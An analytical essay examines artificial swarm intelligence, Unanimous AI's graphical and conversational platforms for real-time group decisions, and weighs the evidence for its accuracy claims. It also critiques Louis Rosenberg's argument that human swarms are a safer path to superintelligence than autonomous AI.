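# Artificial swarm intelligence as an AI safety proposal, and the evidence that real-time feedback improves group judgement

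## What artificial swarm intelligence is and what it is compared with

Artificial swarm intelligence is software that lets a networked group of people answer a question together in real time. The people supply the knowledge and judgement. The software shows them where the group is heading as they decide, and combines their input into one answer. In the original form, the graphical swarm, members pull a shared on-screen puck towards one of several fixed answers. In the conversational swarm, which dates from 2023, they talk in small chat rooms connected by AI agents. Both forms depend on a real-time feedback loop, in which each person's input changes what all the others see before anyone has finished deciding.

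The main developer is Unanimous AI, an American company that the engineer Louis Rosenberg founded in 2014 and still runs. Rosenberg and his staff have written much of the research on the method, and they present it as a safer route to superintelligence than building machines that replace human judgement. They abbreviate the name to "ASI", which most people in AI now read as artificial superintelligence.

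The word "swarm" comes from honeybees. When a colony needs a new home, scouts search an area of about thirty square miles, return, and perform "waggle dances" in favour of the sites they have found, until enough of them back the same one. Rosenberg (2016), drawing on the biologist Thomas Seeley, reports that bees settle on the best site more than 80% of the time. People have no such signal, so he designed an interface in which they pull a puck instead. Whether people gain from this what bees gain from dancing has to be tested. One difference that could matter is that a scout has visited the site it dances for, while a member of a human swarm may be guessing.

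### Other things that go by the same name

Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989, in work on robots. Researchers in this field study groups of simple machines, real or simulated, that follow local rules and coordinate their movement without a central controller. In artificial swarm intelligence, the members of the swarm are people. Research on robot swarms sometimes includes people too, but as operators. For example, Rockbach and Bennewitz, in *The Design of Self-Organizing Human-Swarm Intelligence*, ask how a person should steer a robot swarm through an interface.

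Ant colony optimisation and particle swarm optimisation are even less like artificial swarm intelligence, because they are computer search procedures in which no person takes part once the program starts. In particle swarm optimisation, a set of trial solutions moves through a space of possible answers, each drifting towards the better solutions its neighbours have found.

In the news of 2026, a "swarm" is usually a group of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that split up a task, exchange messages and act with little human input. Rosenberg set out to build nearly the opposite, but the difference is now smaller because his company puts agents into its human groups. Unanimous AI's *We've Been Busy* (2026) describes a 40-minute session on the football World Cup in which AI agents argued alongside the human participants as "peers".

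### From UNUM to Thinkscape

The first platform appeared in 2015 as UNUM. Rosenberg's *Human Swarms, a real-time method for collective intelligence* (2015) called the activity "social swarming" and described online groups that settled on an answer within seconds. The name soon became UNU, and by February 2016 a reporter for The Next Web (2016) could join a session on the American presidential election and help pull the puck. In March 2019 Unanimous AI (2019) announced a test release of Swarm, UNU's successor, as an on-demand service for business teams.

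Graphical swarms work only where somebody can lay out the possible answers in advance. Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, concedes that they have done best on narrow tasks: estimating a number, giving a probability, choosing from a list, ranking items. Open discussion would remove that limit, but it breaks down as groups grow. He puts the ideal size at four to seven people and writes that by ten or twelve the exchange has become a series of monologues. The conversational swarm is meant to avoid this by splitting a large group into rooms of roughly the ideal size, with an AI agent in each room that passes points to and from the others. The company sells it as Hyperchat AI on a platform called Thinkscape.

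Company documents differ on how many people Thinkscape can hold at once. Rosenberg's chapter gives 400, while Unanimous AI (2026) gives 250 in a release of 13 July and refers to "teams of any size" in a release of 23 November.

The claims about customers also come from the company. In May, Unanimous AI (2026) listed Fortune 500 corporations, major-league sports teams, hedge funds, the US Department of Energy and the United Nations as users of Swarm or Thinkscape, without saying which organisation had used which product, or for how long. The November release names the US Air Force and Fortune 1000 companies as current Thinkscape users. The Air Force connection is the best documented. It includes a contract to build the technology into Microsoft Teams and a second contract, which Unanimous AI (2026) announced on 27 July, for a voice system that would let dozens of people report to one commander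 at the same time. The second is a Phase I award, the first stage of a federal programme for small businesses. Its stated purpose is to let the company and Carnegie Mellon University "quantify the benefits" of such networks, so it shows interest in the technology but is not evidence that the benefits exist.

### Galton's ox and the rival methods

Any claim that swarming makes groups smarter needs a comparison, and the oldest is the median of individual guesses. At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, some 800 visitors bought cards and wrote down what they thought an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton analysed the cards and published the result in *Nature* the following year. The median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% away from the actual weight of 1,198 pounds.

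Independent aggregation means collecting answers from people who have not influenced one another and combining them by mean, median or majority vote. It works because some people guess too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels, but an error that everyone shares remains however many people one asks. Rosenberg tells the story of Galton's ox and argues that averaging works for estimating an ox's weight but is of little use for the open-ended problems that organisations face. He may well be right, but most of the published tests of swarming use questions with a checkable answer, and on those independent aggregation is a serious competitor.

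Two common ways to combine a group's answers are the survey average, which is the mean or median of numerical answers, and the majority vote, which selects the option that most people chose. A few absurdly high guesses will raise the mean but barely change the median, which is why Galton preferred the median.

An expert panel relies on choosing a few knowledgeable people instead of asking many. They vote or talk until they agree. Talking lets them exchange reasons, but it also gives extra weight to whoever is senior, loud or first to speak.

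Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange views without being swayed by seniority. Each expert answers in private. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, typically the median and the spread, often with anonymous reasons, and each expert may revise their answer. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the final median as the group's answer.

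In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar when a team wins and sells for 60 cents, one can read the price as a probability of roughly 60%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Polymarket, which appears in several of the company's comparisons, is a prediction market.

In *Artificial Swarm Intelligence*, Rosenberg and Willcox (2019) argue that votes, polls, surveys and prediction markets treat each participant as a passive source of data, whereas a swarm makes each participant an active part of a control system. This description fits surveys but fits markets poorly, since every trader can see the current price and react to it. They answer that trades happen in sequence, each between only one buyer and one seller. But Rosenberg later objects that earlier trades sway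 later ones and produce bubbles, which means that participants in a market influence each other too much. Participants in a swarm also learn what others think by watching the puck, so the same worry applies there.

Their list leaves out Delphi, the method most similar to a swarm. Delphi also shows members the group's position before they commit themselves, but it does so slowly, in rounds. A survey gives no feedback, so if a swarm beats a survey, the reason could be feedback of any kind. Only a comparison with something like Delphi would show what real-time feedback adds.

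### How studies keep score

Six measures recur in the research.

- Percentage correct is the share of questions on which the chosen answer turned out to be right.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the answer and the truth, ignoring direction, so that misses of 10 too high and 20 too low average 15.
- The Brier score, for forecasts given as probabilities, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not); zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.
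- The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, say an X-ray that does show pneumonia, receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two sets of judgements beyond what chance would produce, so that two doctors who agree on 80% of cases when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6.
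- A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference; by convention researchers call a result significant below 0.05, which says nothing about whether the difference is big enough to matter.

The choice among these measures can change how firm a result looks. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, had small groups on Thinkscape forecast baseball games with and without an AI agent that looked up facts. The agent's presence raised the percentage of winners picked correctly from 60.0% to 76.4% (p = 0.050, the conventional threshold for significance). On the same forecasts, the mean absolute error fell by 25% (p = 0.006). Percentage correct discards information that mean absolute error keeps, because it counts a narrow miss the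 same as a large one.

### Better than whom?

*Human Swarms and Honesty Detection* (2017) states, as the company's writing typically does, that swarms outperform their individual members as well as polls, votes and markets. This statement combines three claims that need different evidence.

The easiest test for a swarm to pass is doing better than its typical member. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, one of the company's studies, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) asked groups of 25 to 30 people to pick fantasy football players over eleven weeks. The swarm outperformed 66% of those who had filled in a survey, a significant gain over the median individual (p = 0.020). But simple arithmetic guarantees that a plain average passes a very similar test. Suppose two people guess the weight of Galton's ox, which was 1,198 pounds,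 at 1,100 and 1,250. They miss by 98 and 52, or 75 on average, while the mean of their guesses misses by only 23. If both guess too high, at 1,250 and 1,300, they miss by 77 on average and so does their mean. The mean's error can equal the members' average error but never exceed it. A swarm that beats its typical member may therefore have done no better than a plain average of its members' guesses.

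Rosenberg sets a stricter standard for what he calls collective superintelligence, which is that the group should outperform every one of its members. Arithmetic does not guarantee that a group will meet it. Rosenberg, Baltaxe and Pescetelli's *Crowds vs Swarms* (2016) reports a swarm that came close, outperforming 98% of the individuals in the study. The standard means little on a single question, because somebody in a large enough crowd will guess the right number by luck.

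The claim that bears directly on the technology is that a swarm does better than an aggregate of the same members' independent answers. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) showed about 240 people a photograph of a jar of gumballs and compared individual guesses, the mean guess and the answer of a conversational swarm. Rosenberg later reported that the average individual was off by 55%, the survey average by 25% and the swarm by 12%. Simple averaging therefore accounts for 30 of the 43 percentage points between individual and swarm, and the swarm adds the other 13. The swarm's advantage might have been smaller against the median, since guesses about jars tend to include a few enormous ones that distort the mean.

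A fair test of this kind should use the same people, or people assigned at random, with the same information and comparable time to think. If members fill in a survey and then swarm on the same questions, some of the improvement may come from having thought twice. Rosenberg and Willcox instead draw their comparison from a single session, in which 87 Republican voters predicted the winner of their party's 2016 presidential primary. They treat the first moment, before anyone could react to anyone else, as a stand-in for a survey. Marco Rubio was narrowly ahead at that point, but twenty seconds later the group had settled on Donald Trump, who won. This comparison uses the same people throughout, but it covers only one question, which the developer chose as an illustration.

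The last claim is that swarms beat experts or markets. According to Unanimous AI, 25-person teams on Thinkscape correctly predicted 62% of 50 professional basketball games, against 55% for Polymarket, a difference of three or four games. A customer who wants good forecasts might reasonably care most about this comparison. But it doesn't isolate the source of the advantage, because the 25 people and the Polymarket traders are different people, and the same 25 answering a survey separately might also have beaten the market. A swarm of novices could also do much better than its own members' average and still lose to a bookmaker.

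## How a session turns many people's input into one answer

Members of a swarm session see different things from survey respondents, spend longer on the question and do not all have equal influence on the answer. Any of these differences could improve the answer, so one needs to know exactly what happens between the question and the result.

### Inside a graphical swarm

Members log in from their own computers and see a question, a hexagon with the possible answers around its edge, and a puck in the middle. The person who asks the question normally writes the answers, although Rosenberg also let members suggest them during a session on the first platform. Each member uses a mouse or a finger to move a graphical magnet beside the puck and pull the puck towards the answer they favour.

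The closer a magnet is to the puck's rim, the harder it pulls, as Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer (2020) explain in *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms*. A magnet that touches the rim does not pull at all. Since the puck keeps moving, members have to keep adjusting their magnets or lose influence. The developer treats a strong, sustained pull as a sign of conviction. That seems reasonable, but pulling hard also takes attention and skill with a mouse. A doctor who is certain of a diagnosis will still pull weakly while glancing back at the X-ray for five seconds.

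The server combines all the pulls into one net force, which moves the puck. The puck has a simulated mass, damping and friction, so it speeds up and slows down gradually. Pulls in opposite directions cancel. A pull towards one answer also holds the puck back from the answers on the far side, so members can oppose an option they dislike as well as support one they like. Everyone then sees the puck's new position and can hold steady, pull harder, ease off or switch to another answer. The cycle repeats until the puck reaches an answer or time runs out.

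Published accounts disagree about how much members see of each other. Willcox and colleagues write that members can see each other's pull. In *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists* (2022), Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues write that members know the group's intent but not one another's identity, expertise or preferences. Yet they also describe a screen on which several magnets pull the puck in opposing directions. Perhaps they mean only that members can't tell whose magnet is whose. The difference matters because a member who sees every magnet can count supporters, as in a live poll, while a member who sees only the puck learns only the net result.

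Sessions are short. In the study by Willcox and colleagues, ten groups each answered 25 questions, taking 18.8 seconds per question on average and never more than 60. If the puck has not reached an answer when time runs out, the platform records "no consensus". This happened once in the study by Shah and colleagues, when five trainee radiologists could not agree on one of 36 knee scans. In a company patent, *Systems and methods for hybrid swarm intelligence* by Rosenberg, Pescetelli and Baltaxe (2019), the answer depends at least partly on elapsed time and on how close the pointer is to each target. The patent also covers machine agents that pull on the pointer alongside the human members, so the company had planned for mixed groups well before it put language models into chat rooms.

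### Who switches, and who counts for more

In a study by Willcox and colleagues, 238 people rated the importance of various school subjects from 1 to 5, first in a survey and then as swarms. They spent about 80% of their time in the swarm pulling for their first choice, but 44% switched at least once. Those who switched usually moved one step towards the group's median or all the way to it, and very rarely away from it. People might behave this way whether they were learning from others or merely giving way to them.

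By the end, swarm members were also pulling for ratings 0.70 points higher on average than those they had given in the survey. After the researchers adjusted for this general rise, the swarm and the survey still gave significantly different results on 11 of the 25 questions. The study shows that swarming changes answers, but it cannot show that it improves them, because there is no correct answer to how important algebra is.

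Members do not all have equal power over the puck. The software compares their behaviour over time, infers how convinced each of them is, and continually adjusts the strength of their magnets. According to Shah and colleagues, the algorithm considers:

- the number of members;
- their initial preferences;
- whether they stay consistent or change their minds;
- their level of conviction;
- whether the answers form a scale, such as "low, medium, high", or are separate categories.

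The weighting is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot recalculate a swarm's answer from its members' movements. Nor can they tell how much of an improvement came from members reacting to each other and how much came from the company giving some members more weight. The company has published behavioural data from more than 350 swarms, which helps researchers study how members reacted to each other because it shows when they switched and in which direction. To measure the effect of the weighting, researchers would need to run the same sessions again with every magnet equally strong.

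### An illustration with ten people

This invented example leaves out the puck's mass and friction and the company's weighting. Ten people predict which of three films will win a prize. Four favour film A, three favour B and three favour C, so A would win a vote.

A's supporters picked it mainly because they have heard of it, and they pull at 0.4 of full strength. B's supporters pull at 0.9 and C's at 0.6. The three answers are evenly spaced around the puck, so half of every pull towards A or C works against B. The net force towards B is the total pull for B minus half the total pull for A and C.

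| Time step | People pulling for A, B, C | Total pull for A, B, C | Net force towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 3 | 1.6, 2.7, 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 3 | 0.8, 3.7, 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1, 7, 2 | 0.4, 4.7, 1.2 | 3.9 |

At the first step the puck starts moving towards B, although B has fewer supporters than A. Two of A's supporters see that they are losing and switch to B, where they pull at 0.5. At the third step another of A's supporters and one of C's do the same, and the puck reaches B.

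If everyone had pulled equally hard and nobody had switched, the puck would have gone to A. Whether B is the better answer depends on why its supporters pulled so hard. If they had seen all three films, the session gave better-informed people more influence, which a simple vote cannot do. If they were just fans of B's director, it let three biased people control the result.

Seven people are pulling for B at the end, but only three chose it on their own. The other four moved after seeing where the puck was going, so the near-unanimous finish is much weaker evidence than seven independent votes. A survey could also have produced B without any feedback, if it had included a question about confidence and weighted the answers by it.

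### From pulls to a probability

In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019) had radiologists judge how likely it was that a patient had pneumonia. The answers around the puck were five ranges: 0–5%, 5–25%, 25–65%, 65–85% and 85–100%. Landing on one of these ranges gives only a coarse result, so the researchers used a calculation they call "swarm interpolation" to turn a session into a single probability.

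It gives each range a value, which is its midpoint, and a weight, which depends on how hard the group pulled towards it. With F(i) as the pull towards range i and v(i) as its midpoint, the formulas are:

w(i) = F(i)² ÷ the sum of F² over all ranges

probability = the sum of w(i) × v(i)

In the researchers' worked example, the group was split between 0–5% (midpoint 2.5%) and 5–25% (midpoint 15%), with more force towards the second, and the result was 11.1%. If nobody pulled towards any other range, the second must have had a weight of about 69%, so the group pulled towards it about one and a half times as hard as towards the first. Without the squaring, the same pulls would have given about 10%. Squaring favours the stronger side, so a two-to-one advantage in force becomes a four-to-one advantage in weight.

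Interpolation keeps information that a single choice discards, because a narrow decision and a unanimous one produce different numbers. But the result can never fall below 2.5% or rise above 92.5%, even if everyone is certain. Patel and colleagues describe the refined value as lying within the range the swarm chose with the puck, but their formulas do not guarantee this. If a group narrowly settled on 0–5% over 25–65%, the formula would give a little over 20%, which is in neither range.

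### Inside a conversational swarm

Members of a conversational swarm type or speak instead of moving a puck, and language models connect them and add up their views. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) describe a session in which 81 Republican voters discussed which of six presidential candidates the American public would support most. The software divided them at random into 15 rooms of five or six people and gave them six minutes.

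Two kinds of agent connect the rooms in this design. An observer agent reads a room's chat in batches and picks out new suggestions, the reasons people give for and against them, and how strongly each person seems to feel. A surrogate agent posts the summary from a neighbouring room in its own room's chat, writing in the first person as if it were another member. For example, someone in one room might write that a candidate has governed a large state well, and a minute later the surrogate agent next door might remark that his experience as governor should help him. Participants knew about this arrangement because the researchers had shown them a 90-second animation explaining it.

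Later versions give both jobs to the surrogate agent, and often connect every room to every other instead of only to its neighbours. Rosenberg stresses that surrogate agents bring in no outside information. However, they adjust their wording and emphasis to convey how strongly people in the other room feel.

He also argues that the structure limits the influence of domineering people, since they can dominate only their own room and their ideas must win support elsewhere on merit. Fourteen rooms produce fourteen different opening ideas, so whoever speaks first has less effect on the whole group. Both arguments are plausible, but they assume that the agents report fairly, because language models choose which ideas reach the next room and how to present them.

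### How chat becomes a score

In the session with the 81 voters, the software ran GPT-3.5, a language model, after every five messages in a room, or at most 15 seconds after a new message. The model scored how much each person favoured or opposed each candidate, from −3 to +3. Anyone who had expressed no view on a candidate counted as 0. The software then averaged each candidate's scores across all 81 people, and the candidate with the highest average at the end became the group's answer.

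Strength of feeling matters here, as it does with the puck. Suppose two people out of ten argue strongly for one option, scoring +3 each, three mildly prefer another, scoring +1 each, and the other five say nothing. The first option scores 0.6 and the second 0.3, although the second has more supporters. The software counts people, not messages, so writing more does not by itself give anyone more influence. But someone who writes bluntly may score higher than someone equally convinced who writes politely.

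Treating silence as neutral also means that an option nobody discusses can finish above one that people have examined and criticised. The system recorded only two reasons in favour of Tim Scott and none against, and he ended with an average of −0.05. Vivek Ramaswamy, with 11 reasons in favour and 35 against, ended with −0.13. Neither came near winning, so this didn't affect the result, but it could in a closer contest.

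The gumball experiment used different rules. *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* explains that the software averaged ten possible answers, weighting each by its support in the chat, and did not show participants the average while they talked. They could learn the wider group's position only from the agents' messages. This feedback is less direct than a moving puck because it arrives later, in words, and after a model has selected what to pass on.

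### Where a summary can go wrong

Members' input passes through a language model at two points, when the model carries arguments from room to room and when it scores members' views. Rosenberg and colleagues write that they checked the scoring by hand and found it highly accurate, but they give no error rate. Sarcasm, half-finished thoughts and remarks such as "she'd be good, but she can't win" are easy to mislabel, especially when members are asked who will win but keep talking about who should win.

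The system's summary about Ron DeSantis, the candidate the group selected, also does not show how many people raised each objection. It states that 24 participants argued against him "because they believe he is scandalous", too close to Trump, anti-science and several other things, and it ends with what "they" believe overall. It is unlikely that all 24 held all of these views. The summary counts 62 participants arguing in his favour, so either at least five of the group's 81 members appeared on both sides or the model miscounted.

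The same loss could occur between rooms while people are still deciding, when it would do more harm. When a surrogate agent makes a point in the first person, members cannot easily judge whether it represents one person or six. A point could also return to its original room in new words and look like independent support. And because the agent matches its emphasis to how strongly it infers a room feels, a wrong inference would change how persuasive the point sounds in the next room.

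Researchers could measure this by asking the members of a room whether the agent's message represented them fairly, or by planting a minority argument in one room and recording how often it reached the others intact.

### Agents that bring in facts

A contributor agent adds information that nobody in the group has supplied. Rosenberg has it speak only when the room has not yet discussed the information and it is likely to help, whether it supports or undermines an idea under debate. Each room has its own contributor agent, so people in different rooms may hear different facts, and the surrogate agents can then spread the ones that people find useful.

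Schumann and colleagues distinguish reactive agents, which answer only when a member asks, from proactive agents, which look for gaps in the discussion on their own. Their proactive agent checks the chat after any new activity. A language model scores the latest exchange for how urgently the group needs information and whether finding it would take research. A direct question or a specific factual doubt scores high, and general background scores low. The software compares the urgency with the amount of conversation since the agent last spoke, so the agent answers questions quickly but waits before volunteering background. The agent then searches the web for several facts, stores them, and writes a short message that names its source.

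The agent is not supposed to offer opinions, but its choice of facts can have much the same effect. In one discussion of a baseball game, the group preferred Boston. The agent found and presented evidence in favour of San Francisco's pitcher, and the group's forecast then moved slightly towards San Francisco. A well-informed colleague might do the same, but the group's answer then depends partly on which pages the agent's search returned.

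### What else separates a swarm from a survey

Feedback is only one of the differences between the two methods. When a swarm does better than a survey, each of the following could account for some of the gain:

- Members of a swarm often spend more time on the question. The radiologists in the study by Patel and colleagues never took more than a minute to read an X-ray and answer alone, and then spent another 15 to 60 seconds on it as a swarm. The gumball experiment avoided this problem by allowing up to four minutes for each method.

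- Many studies run the survey first, so the swarm gives people a second look. Shah and colleagues left 15 days between the two to weaken memory of the scans. Willcox and colleagues found no significant difference between people's survey answers and their positions one second into the swarm, which suggests that moving to a new interface changes little. But one second is too short for anyone to reconsider.

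- Swarms give more weight to people who seem convinced, while most surveys count everyone equally. Shah and colleagues asked their radiologists to rate their own confidence and compared the swarm with the most confident person's answer. This is a useful check, but it uses one person's answer and ignores the rest, so it is not the same as weighting everyone by confidence.

- A swarm has to converge. A survey can report that a group is evenly split, whereas members of a swarm must compromise before time runs out or produce no answer. Questions without an answer can also distort a comparison, because they tend to be the hard ones. Shah and colleagues dealt with this by removing the scan on which the trainees could not agree from the results of the other methods as well.

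- In a conversational swarm, members hear reasons as well as positions. One person who knows how to estimate the volume of a jar can help everyone in the room, and might have helped them just as much by writing the method at the top of a survey.

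## The argument that human swarms are a safer path than machine superintelligence

Rosenberg claims that artificial swarm intelligence could lead to superintelligence without the danger of creating minds that don't share human values. This is a much larger claim than that swarms beat surveys, which would itself make them useful to forecasters and managers. He has made it since the first platform appeared, but he has changed both the danger he warns about and the role he proposes for swarms.

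### How the claim has changed since 2015

In *Human Swarming and the future of Collective Intelligence* (July 2015), Rosenberg called swarming "a safer form of A.I." because people remain part of the thinking. He contrasted it with "pure" AI, software that reasons without people and might have goals that conflict with ours. He expected a swarm to share human values and goals however smart it became, because its intelligence comes from human input. He conceded that nobody could prevent researchers from building pure AI, but he hoped that humanity, with billions of brains to connect, could stay one step ahead of it.

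That November, Danaylov (2015) introduced an interview with Rosenberg, *Unanimous AI CEO Dr. Louis Rosenberg on Human Swarming*, by writing that swarming might "buy us some time, if not change the outcome entirely". The summary is Danaylov's, not Rosenberg's, but it fits the July essay, because staying one step ahead of a rival that keeps improving gains time but perhaps nothing else.

Rosenberg put the case more dramatically at a TEDx event in Kansas City on 18 August 2017. Startland News reported that he compared AI to an alien intelligence on its way to Earth that would put its own values and interests before those of every other creature. His solution was a "hive mind" of connected people. According to the description of the video, *New Hope For Humans In An A.I. World* (2017), artificial swarm intelligence "could be our best defense against the emerging dangers of AI". It is hard to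 see how this defence would work, because a swarm only produces answers, and being cleverer than an opponent helps only if one can also act against it.

Rosenberg made the next version of the argument in a November 2023 essay for VentureBeat, which a blog linked to that month under the heading *The promise of collective superintelligence*. He compared swarms with the methods AI companies use to make their systems safe. He named Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which gives a model a set of written principles to follow, and OpenAI's Superalignment programme, to which the company had promised 20% of its computing power. He worried that such work could create a false sense of security, because its developers promise alignment but can't predict whether it will last. He still wanted them to continue, while others pursued alternatives such as his own.

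His worry about alignment is reasonable, but it also applies to swarms. Nobody has built a superintelligent group of people, so nobody can predict how one would behave in the long run either.

By 2025, Rosenberg was also warning about AI in workplace decisions. In his chapter on collective superintelligence, he writes that AI agents may soon reach what managers perceive as "Cognitive Supremacy". Managers might then leave important decisions to the agents, assuming that they know more and reason better. He considers this dangerous because many decisions also require human values and sensibilities, and he proposes that large groups of people deliberate together with the agents. In this version of the argument, managers could cause the problem by trusting a helpful machine too much, even if no machine is hostile.

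In a release dated 23 November 2026, the president of Unanimous AI, David Baltaxe, calls collective superintelligence the "safest pathway for integrating AI agents into the human workforce". This claim is much narrower than the one from 2015. It compares swarms with other ways of using AI agents, and it could be true even if swarms did nothing to reduce the risk from machine superintelligence. The evidence in the release is a result about forecasting accuracy, which doesn't test safety.

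### The argument in three premises

Rosenberg makes his case in essays and talks and doesn't set it out formally. Put as steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Software that connects people can make groups intelligent enough to do the work for which others want superintelligent machines.
2. A system made of people keeps human values, however intelligent it becomes.
3. Organisations and governments would use such systems in place of autonomous AI, or put them in charge of it.

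If all three claims are true, building human swarms is safer than building machines that think without us. The conclusion requires all three. For example, a highly intelligent and humane swarm would protect nobody if it went unused while others ran dangerous machines.

The older versions of the argument depend mostly on the first premise, since a group that hopes to stay ahead of machines has to improve as fast as they do. The versions from 2025 and 2026 don't require the group to be as intelligent, but they depend heavily on managers choosing to convene a group.

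### Can groups become intelligent enough?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a far higher standard for collective superintelligence than Rosenberg does. He defines it as a system of many smaller minds that vastly outperforms every existing cognitive system across many very general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. Twenty-five fans who together pick a better fantasy baseball team than any of them could alone would meet Rosenberg's standard but fall far short of Bostrom's. Such results therefore provide little evidence about the first premise.

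Bostrom regards networks and organisations as one possible path to superintelligence. In *SRG 4*, Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on his book, summarised his view that connected people become more capable when they have better communication channels, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of pooling what they know. He also considers the whole internet a candidate. A swarm platform would fit this account as a way of pooling knowledge. But Bostrom expects most of the paths to end in machine superintelligence anyway.

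One reason is that a digital mind could have hardware components ten million times faster than neurons, and they could communicate about two million times faster. These are Bostrom's figures, which Grace reports in her next set of notes, *Superintelligence 5*. Developers can also copy and edit a program, but not a person. A swarm platform improves the connections between brains but doesn't change the brains themselves.

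How much a group gains from working together also depends on the task. Bostrom expects collective superintelligence to be especially good at work that people can split into parts and do at the same time. Grace gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet, which someone working at ten times normal speed would find ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes a similar point about companies, which are superhuman at work that divides well among many employees and somewhere between poor and very good, by human standards, at the rest. Guessing the number of gumballs in a jar is easy to divide, but a long mathematical proof is not, because each step depends on the one before.

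Old experiments on small groups support the same conclusion. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes one from 1932, in which groups of four did much better than individuals on the problems that at least some participants could solve, partly because members caught each other's mistakes. Nobody solved the last two problems, alone or in a group. In another experiment, from 1952, groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions. These experiments used short puzzles and very small groups, so they can't rule out that a thousand well-connected people could do something new. But they do show that a group can be more reliable than its members and still be unable to solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

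In a comment on Grace's notes, Phil Goetz estimated that the number of scientists grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of significant advances per scientist fell by about as much. The growth figure is partly a guess from the number of journals, and "significant" advances are hard to count. Goetz attributes the fall to poor organisation, because scientists cannot absorb most of what their colleagues produce. If so, Rosenberg is working on the right problem. Goetz thinks solving it would have effects similar to a sudden leap in machine intelligence. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If they are right, connecting more people would achieve much less.

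Rosenberg could answer all of this by adding AI to the group, as he now does. A participant in Grace's reading group had the same idea years earlier. He or she argued that a team of people with better and better AI tools has no upper limit and could be the way to keep AI under control. Another participant objected that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but said the AI's abilities would achieve nothing without people to direct them.

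I find the objection more important than the exchange made it seem.

Adding AI agents to the group makes the first premise easier to defend but the second harder, because the more of the intelligence the agents supply, the less one can infer about the group's values from its human members.

### Does a system made of people keep human values?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, shares Rosenberg's belief that AI is safer when it is connected to people. In a talk on 19 November 2025, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can all do things that no individual can. He sees AI as another way of extending human relationships, and warns that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because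 the systems lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

Yet Weyl's examples pose a problem for the second premise, because corporations, states and religions consist entirely of people and some have done enormous harm. Kuipers (2012), who thinks the risk of robots taking over is very small, describes corporations as artificial agents that already live among us and argues that society still needs ways to make them behave responsibly. Bostrom likewise warns, in a passage quoted on the site organism.earth, that a society with greater collective intelligence need not be better off or wiser.

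Weyl puts more weight on how people are connected. He praises Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people how posts fit into clusters of opinion and where opposing clusters agree. He blames social media, which also connect people, for worsening polarisation. He also stresses common knowledge, information that everyone has and knows everyone else has. A graphical swarm creates some of this because all members watch the same puck. A conversational swarm probably creates less, because people in different rooms hear different messages.

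A swarm can also reflect human values while giving little say to some of the people its decisions affect. Suppose the residents of a town use a swarm to decide where to put a waste dump. They may quickly agree on the district with the fewest participants. The system has accurately represented the participants' values, but the people who will live beside the dump had little say. The same problem applies to a swarm of hedge fund traders or military officers, whose answers affect many people outside the group.

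Members may disagree among themselves too. Rosenberg argues that polls entrench divisions while swarms help people find common ground. Swarms may sometimes do this, but their single answer can also hide remaining disagreement. Giving more influence to people with strong convictions could make this worse on moral questions, because those people are not necessarily the wisest.

Rosenberg's defenders could reply that human groups should be compared with a machine whose goals may be entirely alien. People's bad values are familiar, and a group that plans something terrible depends on members who can object, resign or tell a journalist. AI Impacts adds that fences and other physical barriers hold people better than they would hold software. This is a good reply, but it shows that human groups are easier to restrain, not that they keep good values. The point about members objecting also assumes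 that they know what they are helping with, and someone who answers one narrow question about shipping routes may never see the plan it serves.

A swarm's operator has a great deal of power over the result, because they choose the members, word the question, usually list the answers, set the weighting and write the AI agents' instructions. If the operator asks which of four towns should lose its hospital, the group can't answer "none of them" unless that option is on the screen. A dishonest operator could get the answer they wanted and present it as the considered judgement of hundreds of people.

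Committee chairs, pollsters and election officials have similar powers, and societies have learned to limit them. A swarm could draw its members by lot, publish its questions in advance, let members add options and allow outsiders to audit the software. These remedies would probably help, although Unanimous AI's proprietary weighting is an obstacle to a full audit. A committee could adopt the same remedies, so the second premise is defensible only in a modest form: a well-run swarm can represent its members' values about as well as other well-run human institutions do.

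### Would swarms replace autonomous AI, or govern it?

Building a swarm does not stop anyone else from building an autonomous machine, as Rosenberg accepted in 2015. This limits what "safer path" can mean, because choosing a safer method doesn't protect a company from a rival's dangerous one.

He could reply that even a temporary delay is valuable, but swarms could also speed up AI development. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a very intelligent group could design a superintelligent machine. An AI company, for example, could use Thinkscape for its planning meetings and finish its next model sooner. Swarms would give people more time only if they helped people make AI safe, or agree to slow down, more than they helped people build it.

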